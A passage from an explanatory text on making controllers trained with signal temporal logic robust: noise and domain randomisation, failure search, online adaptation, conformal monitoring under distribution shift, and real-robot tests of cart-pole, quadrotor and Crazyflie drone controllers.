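In open-loop control, the random displacements add up. After 49 steps, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0314 × √49 ≈ 0.22 in each direction, on a map about 3 units wide. No list of actions can reduce this spread, so training with noise could only find a path that tolerates it better. A feedback controller can reduce the spread. If it shrinks every deviation by 20% per step, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.05.

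Training with noise cut the feedback controller's failure rate from 34.6% to 5.6%. That is still high for safety-critical uses, and 280 times the 0.02% failure rate that Hashemi and colleagues certify for their noise-free tasks.

The two kinds of control were also trained differently. The open-loop actions came from the STLCG library and the feedback controller from gradient ascent on LB4TL, with 5,000 iterations each. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 to 90 percentage points. A more important limit is that the test noise was the same size as the training noise, so the experiment gives no evidence about stronger noise, a constant wind or a weak motor.

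### Randomised dynamics

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to parameters. Each simulated run uses randomly drawn masses, friction and motor strength, and one controller has to succeed in all the runs. This requires no new mathematics for the robustness loss, because the program can backpropagate through each version of the dynamics and combine the scores.

Suppose the motor strength g of the point on the line can be anything from 0.6 to 1.4. A weight of about 0.53 gives the best worst-case score. It satisfies the requirement over the whole range, whereas a weight of 0.45 fails at the lower end. However, the score at normal strength with the 0.53 weight is lower, 0.31 instead of 0.5.

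With a wider range, there may be no single weight that works for every motor. If g runs from 0.4 to 1.6, the weakest motor needs a weight of at least 0.77 and the strongest needs one of at most 0.62. A controller with memory can still succeed. It commands a displacement of 1, observes how far the point moves, works out g and scales the next action to reach 2.5. Randomisation therefore works best when the controller can infer from its history which version of the dynamics it faces.

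Da and colleagues warn that randomising everything as widely as possible can destabilise training. They describe curricula that start with a narrow range and widen it as the controller improves.

The number of variations matters too. As and colleagues trained controllers for a four-legged robot with 128 and with 8,192 randomised simulations running in parallel. Both did about equally well on average in simulation, but on the real robot, the controller trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward. These controllers learned from ordinary rewards, but the comparison does not depend on that.

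Randomisation also covers only the changes that the designer includes. For example, the weight 0.53 was chosen to handle motor strengths from 60% to 140%, but it takes the point to about 3.2 if its actions arrive one step late.

### Searching for failures and adapting during the run

Leung and Pavone supplement random draws with a search for difficult cases. Their controller drives a simulated car that must slow down inside one region for four seconds, then stop in a goal region, while avoiding an obstacle. A recurrent network takes the car's past trajectory as input, and an image of the map sets the network's initial memory, so one controller can handle many maps.

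Training follows the usual counterexample cycle, with new maps as well as new starts. More rounds of this raised the scores overall.

The loss also includes 32 human demonstrations. Without them, the controller always passed the obstacle on the right and could not reach the first region when that region lay to the left. Searching for failures does not help if gradient ascent cannot get from one route to the other.

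The controller can also change while the car is moving. At each step, the program simulates the rest of the run several times with random disturbances. If the average score is negative, it takes up to one or three gradient steps on the last layers of the network before choosing the action. The table compares this with simpler methods. The last column gives the score on one map with the first region outside its training range.

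| Method | Success in 100 trials | Score on the unfamiliar map |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 48% | −1.08 |
| Feedback without adaptation | 91% | −0.29 |
| Optimising the list of actions during the run | 93% | 0.27 |
| Feedback, up to 1 gradient step | 100% | 0.13 |
| Feedback, up to 3 gradient steps | 100% | 0.42 |

Simulating the rest of the run took about 0.1 seconds. With adaptation, more than 99.5% of the steps took at most 0.3 seconds, which fits within the car's half-second time step. Optimising the list of actions took roughly a second or more in about 10% of steps. The 100% success rate is encouraging, but 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

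All the trials used the same car model for prediction and simulation, and the program was given the distribution of the disturbances. The experiment therefore tests the effects of noise and new maps, but not of errors in the model's equations.

Adaptation can still fail if the program's model is wrong. Suppose θ = 0.315 and the motor is at 80% strength, but the program's predictions assume full strength. Before each step, the program raises the weight just enough for the predicted final position to reach 2. The real point finishes at 1.87, which is better than the 1.75 it reaches without adaptation but still a failure. Each correction is too small because the motor weakens it, and after the last step there is no time for another. Adaptation therefore needs a margin, for the same reason that training does. If the program aims for a predicted position of 2.5 instead, the point finishes at 2.37.

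Learning from the real machine's movements can correct the model error itself, either through a learned model or through reinforcement learning on the robot. As and colleagues made more than 100 real training runs on three robots and found that simply continuing the training can make a controller worse. After the move to the real robot, the learning algorithm's critic predicts future reward wrongly, so the controller learns to choose actions whose future reward the critic overestimates. These actions lead to states where the critic is even less accurate.

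Two measures prevented this decline. The learner either kept old data or first collected some with the unchanged controller, and it updated the controller only once for every 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate. With both measures, the arm returned to an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes. Without the slower controller updates, training did not improve any of the three robots. Robustness could serve as the reward here, but every failed run would happen on the real robot.

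### Guarantees that allow for a shift

A statistical guarantee can still hold after the dynamics change if we have an upper bound on the size of the change in advance. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, measure the difference between the distributions of trajectories in training and in use. One such measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation is at most ε, a controller that fails in a share p of simulated runs fails in at most a share p + ε of real ones.

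Zhao and colleagues use this idea in a monitor that predicts whether a run in progress will satisfy its formula. A network forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and the monitor computes the forecast's robustness. It then subtracts a correction based on how much earlier forecasts overstated the true robustness.

Suppose the corrected score should be a valid lower bound in 80% of runs, and the program has 2,000 recorded forecast errors in ascending order. If no shift is allowed for, the program subtracts the 1,601st error. To allow for a shift of up to ε = 0.142, it subtracts the 1,885th instead. The larger correction makes the monitor more cautious and extends the 80% guarantee to every distribution within ε of the original.

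In Zhao and colleagues' first example, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 60 feet, and the standard deviation of the noise rose from 3 feet in the recorded runs to 3.5 feet in the test. The monitor reached its 80% target only with the larger correction, which allows for this shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same construction and reports a matching pattern. A second version of Zhao and colleagues' monitor bounds each predicate separately to show which part of the formula is at risk. It reached 80% even without allowing for the shift, because it was already more cautious.

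The guarantee becomes empty once ε reaches the allowed failure rate, which leaves some room when that rate is 20% but almost none when it is 0.02%. In a second example, a simulated robot arm picks up a box from a random position in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the shift moves the square by 1 centimetre along both axes. About 10% of the new positions lie outside the old square, so the total variation between the old and new distributions of starting positions is already about 0.1.

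Changed parameters are even harder to cover. If the point's motor drops from 100% to 99% strength, the trajectories shift slightly, and almost none of them were possible before. The total variation between the old and new trajectory distributions is then 1, its maximum, even though a controller with a score of 0.5 would hardly be affected. Total variation depends on how often runs differ and ignores the distance between them, which the error bound uses.

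Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the distributions of forecast errors instead of whole trajectories. They estimate the shift from 800 trajectories of each kind, which would require 800 runs on a real robot. If all 800 succeeded, they would show directly, with 99.5% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.7%. The monitor would still be useful because it can warn of trouble during an individual run.

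### Enlarging the verified region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, combine training and testing in one loop. They use a reward and limits on quantities such as position, speed and angle, not a robustness loss. The limits resemble an "always" formula but include no deadlines or ordered goals.

The program starts with a small region of initial states that a linear controller can handle in a simplified model. It trains a neural controller on this region by trying random changes to the weights, and runs the same counterexample cycle with random initial states and disturbances. Once the controller passes, the program stretches the region along one axis and repeats. If no controller passes on the larger region, the program restores the previous region and stops stretching that axis.

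Passing means that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of runs break a limit or earn less than a stated reward. About 460 runs without a failure are enough to show this, and it is a much weaker guarantee than the 99.98% certified by Hashemi and colleagues.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart-pole, which has a four-dimensional state, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, which has a 12-dimensional state. If these ratios measure volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57% per dimension, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because its state has more dimensions.

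Curcio and colleagues then ran the controllers on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. One version had been trained with small random noise in its observations and actions. On the cart-pole, it settled in 58 to 86 time steps (less than two seconds) in all six conditions, while the version trained without noise took between 699 and the full 1,000 steps. On the quadrotor, the version trained with noise flew more smoothly and tracked its course more closely, but the other was faster. The linear controller failed when the fan was on.

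Both neural controllers had passed the same statistical check, so the check did not predict this difference. The first-stage controllers had also passed it on their smaller region, but one then failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor controller completed its course in a more detailed simulator.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the region from that of extra training, because the final controllers had also trained for longer. The conclusion is still plausible, since a controller that recovers from more states can also recover from more disturbances. The guarantee covers only the simulated starting states and disturbances.

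### Formula-trained controllers on real robots

Few studies train a controller on STL robustness in simulation and then test it on a real robot. Many comparisons, including the one by Meng and colleagues, are run only in simulation. The Baxter arm that learned to make toast and the wheeled robots in the fire-fighting exercise worked in reality, but their training used data from the real machines, so their success is little evidence of how a controller trained only in simulation would perform.

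The most direct evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who flew two of their controllers on a small Crazyflie drone in 2026. They first retrained both in a simulation that included the geometry of the real scene, a protective cage around the drone and a model of its brushless motors. They did no training on the real drone.

In the random-cue task, where the drone must first avoid a region and then occupy it, the controller succeeded in 37 of 60 flights, or 62%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 74%. The 71.9% average in the main simulations came from different controllers in a different scene, so the difference between the two averages does not measure how much the success rate dropped in the move from simulation to the real drone. The result shows that a controller can learn a task with ordered, timed requirements in simulation and carry it out on a real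 drone more often than not.

The ping-pong task went much worse. The drone had to hit an incoming ball into a target, which in the real test was a box that the ball had to enter from above.

| | Simulation | Real drone, 60 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the ball | 25% | 33.3% |
| Made a valid strike | 3.91% | 6.67% |
| Completed the task | 0.78% | 1.67% |

All three rates were higher on the real drone, so performance did not drop by Da and colleagues' definition. But 1.67% represents a single flight, and the controller was already poor in simulation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low simulated rate to less predictable contact with the cage and to the stricter target. They suggest improving the treatment of uncertain contact, the randomisation, and how reliably training connects each event to the ones before it.

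The ball reached the target in two of the 60 flights. In one of those two, the drone failed to recover from the impact and crashed.
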